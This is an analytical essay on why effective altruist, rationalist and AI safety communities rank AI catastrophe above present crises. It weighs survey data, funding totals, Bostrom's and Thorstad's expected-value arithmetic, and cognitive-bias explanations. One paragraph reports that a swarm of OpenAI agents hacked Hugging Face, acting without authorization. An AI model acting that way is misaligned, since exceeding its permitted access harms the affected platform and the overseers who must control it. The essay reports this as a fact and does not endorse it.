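# Why some communities put AI catastrophe ahead of present crises: psychological and social explanations and their evidence

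## Which communities and priorities are to be explained?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruists, the rationalist community and AI safety researchers took this risk seriously long before most academics or politicians did, and many of them believe that reducing it deserves more money and talent than almost any other cause. Critics, and some insiders, doubt that the strength of the case explains this priority. Some suspect that very large numbers override ordinary judgement. Others point to familiar biases, money and status, a resemblance to religious prophecy, or people's tendency to adopt the beliefs of their friends and employers.

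### The communities

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. According to the Transformer essay *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it began as a small community concerned largely with malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and now directs tens of billions in grants. Many effective altruists, though not all, accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The best-known funder with ties to the movement is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its main funder.

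The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning better, where members have long discussed AI risk. Its central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many prominent AI safety researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction drew them into the field.

The AI safety community works on loss of control and catastrophe. The field was slow to become established in universities. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley. Most academics dismissed the subject until quite recently. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that it was seen as "very fringe". Safety researchers now work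 inside AI companies, at non-profits and increasingly in ordinary computer science departments. They overlap heavily with effective altruists and rationalists, but a figure about one community does not necessarily apply to the others.

The AI ethics community is a different group of researchers, who focus on fairness, accountability and present harms. Many of the critics share its concerns. In their AlgorithmWatch position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to a framework that lets those risks override everything else.

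The term "present harms" covers two kinds of harm already occurring, which critics do not always distinguish. AI causes the first kind. A sceptical essay in Prospect from autumn 2026 lists large amounts of low-quality machine-made content, theft of intellectual property, data centres' heavy energy use, the hidden toll on people who prepare training data, and lost jobs. The second kind, which includes poverty, malaria and climate damage, would exist even without computers. Someone can neglect the harms of AI while giving generously to fight malaria, and the figures below suggest that this is roughly what has happened.

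### What a "short-circuit" would be

The phrase "cognitive short-circuit" covers several explanations in which a person reaches a belief or a priority without weighing the evidence. Psychology has no established theory by that name, and the explanations have little else in common. One concerns arithmetic, another salaries, and another friendship, so evidence for one does not support the others.

Something can lead a person to a belief without bypassing their reasoning. Suppose a student first hears about AI risk from a housemate. If she then reads the arguments and the objections and finds the arguments better, the arguments explain her conclusion, even though the housemate prompted her to look at them. If she adopts the view because everyone in the house holds it, she never weighed the arguments. The two cases look the same from outside, which is one reason why explanations that say people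 bypassed the arguments are easy to propose and hard to test.

### Belief, ranking and prominence

Worry about AI catastrophe can involve a belief about how likely catastrophe is, a ranking of it against other causes, and the place it has in public debate. Any of these can occur without the others, but critics often treat them as a single attitude.

The belief that catastrophe is likely is only a judgement about probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next decade. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, then called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television.

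Ranking catastrophe above other causes is a judgement about where the next dollar or working hour does the most good, which depends on more than how likely catastrophe is. A donor who puts the risk at 1 per cent may rank it first because so much is at stake, while one who puts it at 20 per cent may still buy malaria nets because he sees no useful way to spend money on AI risk. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger similarly recalls that for years he was glad colleagues worked on AI risk but doubted that the work was as important or as tractable as they thought.

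The prominence of AI catastrophe in newspapers, parliaments and television can change while people's beliefs stay the same. Hubinger had spoken up in support of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Prospect observes that neither man's claims were new. Bostrom had published a book on the subject in 2014. Prospect asks why Coxon's posts made such an impact. The question is a good one about public debate, but the answer would not explain how Bostrom or Hubinger formed their views.

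An explanation that fits one of the three may not explain the other two. AI companies' interest in publicity could help explain why warnings reach the front page, but would do little to explain why a student who owns no shares in these companies ranks AI above malaria. A person can also rank a cause higher because the stakes are enormous, without thinking catastrophe any more likely.

### How far the communities do put AI first

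The best evidence on opinion concerns effective altruists. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), about 1,850 respondents rated causes on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. AI risks tied with global health and poverty for first place. About 35 per cent called AI risks a top priority and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty, while about 70 per cent rated each a top or near-top priority. Respondents were more divided on climate change, which 35 per cent rated a top or near-top priority and 38 per cent would give some resources at most.

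Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave 36.6 per cent to near-term causes that help humans, 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes, 24.3 per cent to animals and 10.0 per cent to everything else, according to Ballan's summary of the survey, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (The averages add up to about 106 per cent, so they are best read as approximate.) In 2024, then, the movement as a whole put AI level with global health rather than ahead of present crises.

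The claim that the movement puts AI catastrophe ahead of present crises is closer to the truth for its highly engaged members. Pedersen and Moss report that these respondents allocated 38.9 per cent of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents allocated 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. In regressions that also included age, years in the movement, ethnicity, gender and student status, only engagement made a substantial difference to the allocation. Global poverty was clearly the top priority in the first survey, in 2015, but AI risks have risen steadily in priority since the survey first included them.

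Critics can attribute the gap between core and fringe to social influence, with people believing more the longer they stay among believers. Members can attribute it to learning, since engaged people have met more of the arguments. Or people who disagree may drift away, leaving a core who agreed all along. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an older one helps slightly. In 2019 Rethink Priorities, a research group, found that 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risk. Changes of mind therefore explain part of the gap, although the figures do not show why people changed their minds. Rethink Priorities also warned in the same report against inferring too strong a link between involvement and choice of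 cause.

Longtermism explains less of the priority given to AI risk than critics tend to assume. On average, the 2024 respondents were neutral on whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, and their answers fell into two camps. Those who agreed rated AI risks higher. People who rated AI risks higher also gave almost twice as large a share to the longtermist category, but this is weaker evidence of longtermism than it seems, because the category's label expressly included global catastrophic risks. Someone who expects AI to kill her own children and has no view about the distant future would have given to that category too.

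Organisations have gone further than the membership. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It kept its older material online. A worried newcomer's forum post, *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, gives the planned share of new content on AGI as roughly 80 per cent. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years, so it changed what it promoted more than what it believed. Another sign is a change in the movement's small-donor funds. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* presents a new fund as the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth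 nearly $35 million since 2017, closes.

### Where the money goes

Estimates of spending on AI risk differ widely. Transformer reports that Coefficient has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024. Müller and Spielkamp give $336 million for safety funding by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), from a forum overview of 2023. The funder's own totals are higher. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports commitments of $519 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding over two years ($168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025), with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

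Outsiders cannot easily reconcile these numbers. Open Philanthropy used to publish all its grants, but Coefficient now displays only selected ones, as a participant notes in the forum thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes*. Transformer's count may be lower because it relies on an incomplete public list or a narrower definition. Coefficient's own totals are the better guide to scale, although outsiders cannot audit them from the website.

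Coefficient Giving's global health funding has grown alongside its AI funding. According to *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), it approved over $400 million in 2025 to help people and farm animals. That was somewhat more than it committed to AI. For 2026, it first promised $175 million to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which searches for the most cost-effective health and poverty programmes, and then raised the sum to $1 billion. The largest grant it had ever announced, $276 million with GiveWell as co-funder, pays for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. GiveWell expects its total grants for 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion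 Commitment* (2026).

These figures do not show lasting parity. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient describes the increase as a one-off surge and justifies it by the new philanthropic money it expects later. Some effective altruists think even the surge is a mistake. Dalva, for example, argues that donations to AI, biosecurity and several other fields would return much more over ten years. Still, the surge is strong evidence that the movement has not lost interest in people who are poor today.

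Whether immediate crises are neglected depends on whether their funding is compared with that of other causes or with what is needed. Global health has many more funders than AI safety. Coefficient Giving says that global health has a more established group of philanthropic funders, such as the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies, than many of the other fields it supports. But global health is still badly short of money, and governments are cutting aid. When Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund in September 2026 to help poorer countries through the cuts, it described global aid as falling faster than at any point on record.

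The critics' premise is best supported for present harms from AI. Pedersen and Moss do not list bias, fraud or job loss as separate causes, and Coefficient's headline totals do not show them separately either.

### The reasons the communities give

Effective altruists usually justify their ranking of causes by appealing to scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is the good done by solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar buys. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness depends on how much others already spend, not on how much suffering remains. Ten million dollars doubles the funding of a field that has ten million, but adds only 0.1 per cent to the funding of a field that has ten billion.

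On scale, the argument is that AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone alive and, on longtermist views, for everyone who might live later. On neglectedness, 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 of a "fairly limited amount of work" on the risks. On tractability, Berger says in Coefficient Giving's letter that by early 2025 more capable AI systems had made empirical safety research easier, so that the main things missing were money and talent.

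These communities see the problem as urgent because they think AGI could arrive soon. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that companies will build AGI by 2030. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work*, Coefficient's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports expecting AGI sooner than before because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the systems, and adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if AGI took much longer. As late as March 2026, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

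People disagree in late 2026 about whether the danger is still "speculative". In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient had helped to start, as Smith reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). The incident documents AI agents acting without authorization. It leaves open whether such agents could cause human extinction, and Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, warns in Prospect against regulation built around a "future fantasy".

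Any explanation that bypasses these stated reasons must explain something they don't, such as why people are more confident than the evidence warrants, or why they keep the same ranking when its premises no longer hold. If the stated reasons do explain the priority, it should shift when the evidence does and weaken as the field receives more funding.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes longtermists' interest shifting from extinction towards extreme concentration of human power through AI. She gives reasons that would justify the shift, including that making AI systems share human aims looks more promising than it did and that more people now work on it. William MacAskill, the philosopher most closely associated with longtermism, replied that some correction was due, because the two communities still put perhaps ten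 to a hundred times as much money and labour into AI safety as into the problem of concentrated power. But Hutchinson also lists influences that could have moved people without justifying the shift, such as the wish to keep a broad coalition together, and she suspects herself of deferring to the "general zeitgeist". The stated reasons may therefore not be what caused the shift, even though they predict its direction.

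### The explanations on offer

Critics object to different things. Müller and Spielkamp argue that expected-value sums (each outcome's value times its probability) let remote catastrophes outweigh any present concern. They also argue that a focus on superintelligence suits companies because it leaves their current business alone. Prospect stresses the industry's power to set the terms of debate. Researchers quoted in Transformer take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. They worry about confirmation bias among people who study "rogue" AI behaviour, who may read ambiguous results as support for what they already think. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared academics' old wariness of the field to suspicion of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

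Most of these mechanisms can also lead people to dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe. An investor may profit from believing that AI is safe, and a professor may defer to colleagues who find the subject embarrassing. The table gives the predictions that follow if each mechanism sustains concern.

| Explanation | Mechanism | Main proponents | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large numbers | Vast stakes outweigh small probabilities and all present concerns | Müller and Spielkamp | The ranking barely moves when the estimated probability falls |
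| Thinking errors | Bias distorts the estimate of the risk itself | Researchers quoted by Transformer | Estimates change with framing; believers over-read ambiguous results |
| Money, status, the wish to matter | The belief brings income, standing or purpose | Müller and Spielkamp; Prospect, on the industry | Concern follows personal gain and fades where it is costly |
| Secular end-times belief | A story of doom and rescue meets needs that religion once met | Some scholars of religion; Saphra draws a looser comparison | Belief survives failed forecasts and offers believers a special role |
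| Group dynamics | People take the priority from those they trust, live with or depend on | Transformer; Hutchinson, partly about herself | Views converge and shift together, faster than the evidence |
| The stated reasons | People weigh scale, neglectedness, tractability and timelines | Coefficient Giving; 80,000 Hours | The priority responds to new evidence and to crowding in the field |

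## Do very large numbers override ordinary judgement?

An outcome can be very unlikely and still have a large expected value if it is valuable enough. So if people who might live in the future count as much as people alive today, and there are quadrillions of them, a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs anything a donor could do for the poor or the sick. Critics suspect that the number of possible future people persuades some communities to prioritise AI catastrophe before they have looked at the evidence about AI.

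### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and concluded that each second's delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and arriving a few decades late loses little compared with never arriving. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who wants as much total well-being as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, people now usually use the term to mean the loss from never expanding at all.

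Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* made the argument first by counting only lives on Earth. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for another billion years, and each lives for a century, the future holds 10^16 lives. Lowering existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" (1 in 100 million) is then worth at least 100 million lives. If future minds run on computers, his estimate rises to 10^52 lives. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of that figure being right would make a tiny reduction in risk worth more than saving a billion people.

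Bostrom derived from this a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and said there are other moral ends.

### A million dollars spent two ways

Suppose a donor has $1 million. In 2021 GiveWell estimated that bed nets could save a life for $5,000, a figure that Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses as his benchmark. At that price the money saves about 200 people. Now suppose that the same sum, spent on preventing extinction, would lower its probability by 1 in 10 billion. (This number is purely illustrative.)

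| Who counts | Expected lives saved by the cut | Cut needed to match 200 lives |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people now alive | 0.8 | 1 in 40 million |
| 10^16 future people | 1 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

The two donors agree about AI and about what the money achieves, but only one of them counts future people. The donor who counts only the living should buy bed nets unless the reduction in extinction risk is 250 times larger than estimated. If the other donor counts 10^16 future people, she should fund work to prevent extinction, even if she has overestimated that reduction by a factor of nearly 5,000. Her conclusion depends on the size of the future population, and that size also means the conclusion holds even if the money works far less well than she expects. To that extent, the critics describe the argument correctly.

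### How small a probability is too small?

The thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging shows how very large numbers can lead expected value theory to an absurd conclusion. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying, so he raises the promised reward until, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, it exceeds the value of the wallet. Under expected value theory, you should now hand over the wallet, but hardly anyone thinks you should. Yudkowsky named the puzzle in 2007, so the rationalist community has known about the problem for almost as long as the community has existed.

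Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the principle that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. An EA Forum *Summary* of Hayden Wilkinson's work describes an example called Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research on positronium that has a minuscule chance of bringing about astronomically many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the same work, most theorists have counted such results against the theories that imply them.

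Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. They would presumably then give up another hundredth of the remaining probability to save a million times as many again. About 2,300 such trades bring the probability below 1 in 10 billion. Anyone who wants to avoid accepting such a small chance must at some point refuse a trade that looks just as good as the one before.

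One way out, which the philosopher Bradley Monton defends, is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But two almost identical gambles can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and Wilkinson thinks it absurd that such a small difference should matter so much. Another way out is to let additional value count for less as the total value in the world grows. In that case the right choice today may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* later defends a version of this argument against two published objections. None of this makes it wise to hand over the wallet. A reader can reasonably take the mugging as proof that something is wrong with expected value theory without being able to say what. But people who follow the arithmetic are weighing reasons, and philosophers still take their argument seriously.

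AI risk also resembles the mugging less than it first appears, because the probability of catastrophe is different from the probability that one donor's money prevents it. Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had studied it, though he warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. Those probabilities are not tiny, but a single donor makes only a tiny difference to them, as a single voter does to the odds in a national election. The comparison with the mugger is fair if even the whole field's work would barely change the odds, and only the quadrillions at stake make the effort look worthwhile.

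### Are there really 10^16 people at stake?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that adding happy people to the world is good and that adding more is better. He argues that longtermists still make errors in their calculations that inflate the answer by many orders of magnitude.

His criticism of Bostrom starts with the point that humanity faces the risk of extinction again in every century. If the risk per century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. To reach 10^16 lives on Earth, humanity must survive ten million centuries, and for even a 1-in-100-million chance of doing so, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. Bostrom's seemingly modest "one millionth of one percentage point" would therefore require people to make every century roughly 100,000 times safer than these longtermists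 believe this one to be. People alive today may be able to lower the risk over the next few decades, but they have much less influence over the risk a million years from now.

Thorstad also objects that the usual calculations leave out background risk, the chance that humanity dies out in some other way. Preventing one catastrophe saves only the future people who would live before another one wiped out humanity. In Bostrom's scenario, a constant risk of 20 per cent per century reduces the expected number of future lives from 10^16 to 4 billion. At 1 per cent the figure is about 100 billion, and at 0.1 per cent about a trillion. In the $1 million example, the expected number of lives saved falls from a million to fewer than one, 10 and 100 respectively. In all three cases, spending the money on bed nets would save more lives.

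Advocates often say that the future is very dangerous to show that the work is urgent, but if the danger never ends, humanity can expect only a few more centuries after surviving this one. The astronomical figures hold if risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level, which Thorstad calls the "Time of Perils" hypothesis. A donor who relies on 10^16 must therefore believe that the distant future will be safe, as well as hold a view about AI.

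Thorstad's last correction concerns population. The estimates assume that people will fill the available space, whereas demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That would make the cut in the example worth about three lives. Even in an optimistic model of space settlement by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, long-term work beats global health only if extinction risk is below 1.34 per cent per century. If each colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, that threshold falls to about 0.145 per cent, which is much harder to meet.

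Thorstad shows how much these corrections can matter by applying them to a biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 per cent of its level would, in their most favourable model, cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad limited the effect to this century and added a background risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for global health programmes. With a background risk of 1 per cent, the cost was $13 to $50, so biosecurity was still cheaper. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's less favourable models, biosecurity was more expensive than global health programmes under both assumptions.

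The same formula gives a different result for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought a biological one was. If AI accounts for 10 percentage points of a 20 per cent total risk this century, and $250 billion again removes a hundredth of the AI risk, a year of life costs $50. Thorstad's corrections thus do most to weaken the case for spending when the specific risk being reduced is small.

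A good reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows how many people there will be. In the $1 million example, preventing extinction beats buying bed nets if the expected number of future lives is more than two trillion. The expected number is still above two trillion for a donor who is almost sure that Thorstad is right but gives the 10^16 estimate a chance of just over 1 in 5,000. But this reply brings back the problem of fanaticism raised by the mugger, which is whether so small a chance should decide how a million dollars is spent.

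### The charge of false neutrality

In the AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object to this kind of calculation altogether. They argue that a framework built around preventing human extinction is not neutral, though it looks neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. A benefit to trillions of people is easier to express mathematically than dignity, justice or human rights. In their view, moral views that emphasise these values therefore lose influence because they are hard to calculate with, rather than because they are wrong. On many such views, benefits elsewhere cannot make up for violating someone's basic rights.

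Loi and colleagues also object that the calculations are falsely precise, because the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts what they think rather than from repeated trials, as with a coin toss. They also suspect that the calculations favour dangers with short causal chains. Human rights abuses, for example, could erode democracy, leave countries unable to cooperate and so expose humanity to threats it might otherwise have handled. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists pay it far less attention. They concede that establishing such a bias would take empirical research.

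The complaint about neutrality fairly applies to the example above, which has no row for justice. It also applies to the bed nets, which the example values only by the number of deaths they prevent. The complaint about precision is fair too, but it does not favour either side, because calling the risk negligible is also a subjective estimate.

Loi and colleagues go too far in claiming that longtermists would have to abandon their method to treat present harms as comparably important. Thorstad uses the method, including its assumption that future people count, and finds that present needs often take priority. Effective altruists also don't behave as though the quadrillions had overridden everything else, since in the 2024 survey they gave longtermist causes no larger a share than they gave people in need today.

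### The case without longtermism

Many people who worry about AI say that their concern does not depend on counting quadrillions of future people. If AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone within a decade or two, it threatens people who are already alive, and ordinary concern for them is enough reason to worry. This argument depends on the danger being near, because a danger spread over the next five centuries would fall mostly on people not yet born.

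Bostrom considered a version of this view in 2003. He wrote that, for someone whose obligations are mainly to existing people, the loss from sudden extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He judged that to be in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, which made existential risk a very important concern but "not completely dominating". What such a person should do would depend on where they could help most. Bostrom also suggested that some people then alive might survive long enough to benefit from space settlement. That possibility would make the stakes astronomical even for existing people, but it would also give them a reason to want faster technology, since they would need to reach that point before dying of old age.

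Without such speculation, the arithmetic is manageable. Spending $1 billion on bed nets at $5,000 per life would save 200,000 people. Spending it on AI safety would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025 percentage points, to save as many people in expectation, counting only the 8 billion now alive. How hard that is depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Probability that AI causes extinction | Share of that risk that $1 billion must remove |
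|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 4,000 |
| 1% | 1 part in 400 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 40 |
| 0.01% | 1 part in 4 |

The sum is realistic, since Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than that in 2026. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, the hurdle looks low. For someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, a single year's spending would have to eliminate a quarter of it, which is hard to believe. (Counting years of life instead of lives would favour bed nets somewhat more, because they mostly save young children.)

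The reply therefore refutes the claim that only very large numbers could justify the priority, but it does not establish the priority. No one has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. It might remove none, or even add risk if it helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Because this version of the argument counts only the 8 billion people now alive, its conclusion changes if the probability is inflated or the work does not help. The figure of 10^16 was large enough to protect the conclusion from such errors.

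The swamping account also depends on people relying on longtermist arguments, and effective altruists are divided over longtermism. It therefore fits at most the committed longtermists among those who rank AI highly.

### Do ordinary people weigh extinction this way?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between the first two was greater. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater, because only extinction would end humanity's future.

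Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which of the two gaps was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the gap between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

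Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included an instruction to remember the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a future without war, crime or depression for as long as humanity survived. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Participants | Plain version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Utopian future |
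|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 77% |
| People who put existential risk first | 86% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 95% |

Most people judged as Parfit expected, in both the British sample (1,251 participants) and the American one (855), although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which the researchers take as a hint that careful thought leads people towards Parfit's view.

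That may be so, but participants could also infer the answer the researchers had in mind from a paragraph telling them to remember humanity's long future. Even with the reminder, half of the British sample and most of the American one disagreed with Parfit. The existential risk group was also small. Only 28 of its members answered the plain version after giving the expected ranking, and 24 of them found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert's team recruited the group through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and specialist social media groups, so the answers cannot show whether people join because they already think this way or learn to after joining. Because the task involved no probabilities, it shows that these people value the future highly but does not show that they would pursue any chance of saving it, however small.

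The American and Oxford samples were the team's own replications, and no independent replication appears to have been published. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work, but it used different questions. When asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

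Coleman and colleagues then gave about half of 568 American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences. Most of those trained answered the practice questions correctly, and the researchers told them to apply the method to extinction. The training made no difference to how they ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more vivid, and the median probability at which participants said extinction should come first fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but their priorities again did not change.

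So ordinary people do not weigh extinction as Bostrom does, even after a short lesson in how to. They may still think it a real possibility. The median American in one sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but said the chance would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to become the top priority. A 5 per cent chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths, counting only people now alive. Some participants may doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk, and others may care more about relieving suffering now. Coleman and colleagues did not examine either possibility closely, and cannot rule out that people keep the same priorities whatever the numbers.

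## Which thinking errors could inflate or shrink the perceived risk?

The comparison between AI safety and bed nets depends heavily on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people may judge badly. A donor could weigh costs and benefits carefully and still choose the wrong priority because she started from a probability ten times too high or too low.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered research into heuristics, the mental shortcuts that usually give good quick answers, and biases, the systematic errors those shortcuts cause. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied this research to human extinction and assured readers that the results were robust. Psychologists have since repeated many of their field's famous experiments and often failed to get the same results, so it matters how well each bias has replicated.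 It also matters whether each bias would inflate or shrink the perceived risk, since critics of the AI safety community tend to cite those that would inflate it and campaigners tend to cite those that would shrink it.

### Vivid films and missing precedents

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether R is more often the first letter of an English word or the third. Most people said the first, although the third is more common. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park". But Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in 1998 and found that ease of recall explained people's guesses poorly.

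More relevant evidence comes from a 1978 study, described by Yudkowsky, in which people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, but disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that their errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with selective reporting in two newspapers. Some of this pattern would appear even without selective reporting, because people who are unsure tend to guess towards the middle.

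If vivid examples raise estimates, films about murderous machines could make an AI takeover seem likelier than it is. Yudkowsky complains that reporters treat *The Terminator* almost as something that happened once and might happen again. A Fast Company opinion writer adds that headlines about killer robots attract more clicks than balanced assessments do. But people who want the public to worry more also blame films. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that films teach audiences to expect the hero to win. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) worry that films make a takeover look like something for superhero villains. None of these writers measured how films affect anyone's estimate of the risk.

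Availability can also lead people to overlook a danger that has no precedent. Yudkowsky cites research on people who live on flood plains, who seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Humanity has no memory of extinction, so people may underestimate that risk too. PauseAI describes a related tendency, normalcy bias, in which people facing a serious threat assume that life will go on as usual. It says about 80 per cent of people show this bias in disasters. One of its examples is the attack on the World Trade Center, where survivors waited an average of six minutes before leaving and about 1,000 people first shut down their computers.

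In the closest classic experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of the people waiting alone, 75 per cent reported it. Someone reported it in only 38 per cent of groups of three, and when a participant waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent reported it. Later reviews confirm that people are less likely to act when others are present, though the effect is weaker when the danger is obvious. Yudkowsky thinks people may similarly be checking whether anyone else is alarmed about extinction.

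The comparison assumes what doubters dispute, which is that there is smoke in the room. A person who ignores a forecast may simply have found it unconvincing. The expectation that life will go on has also served people well, since, as PauseAI concedes, every prediction of the end of the world so far has been wrong. (That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it.)

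### Bad news and personal optimism

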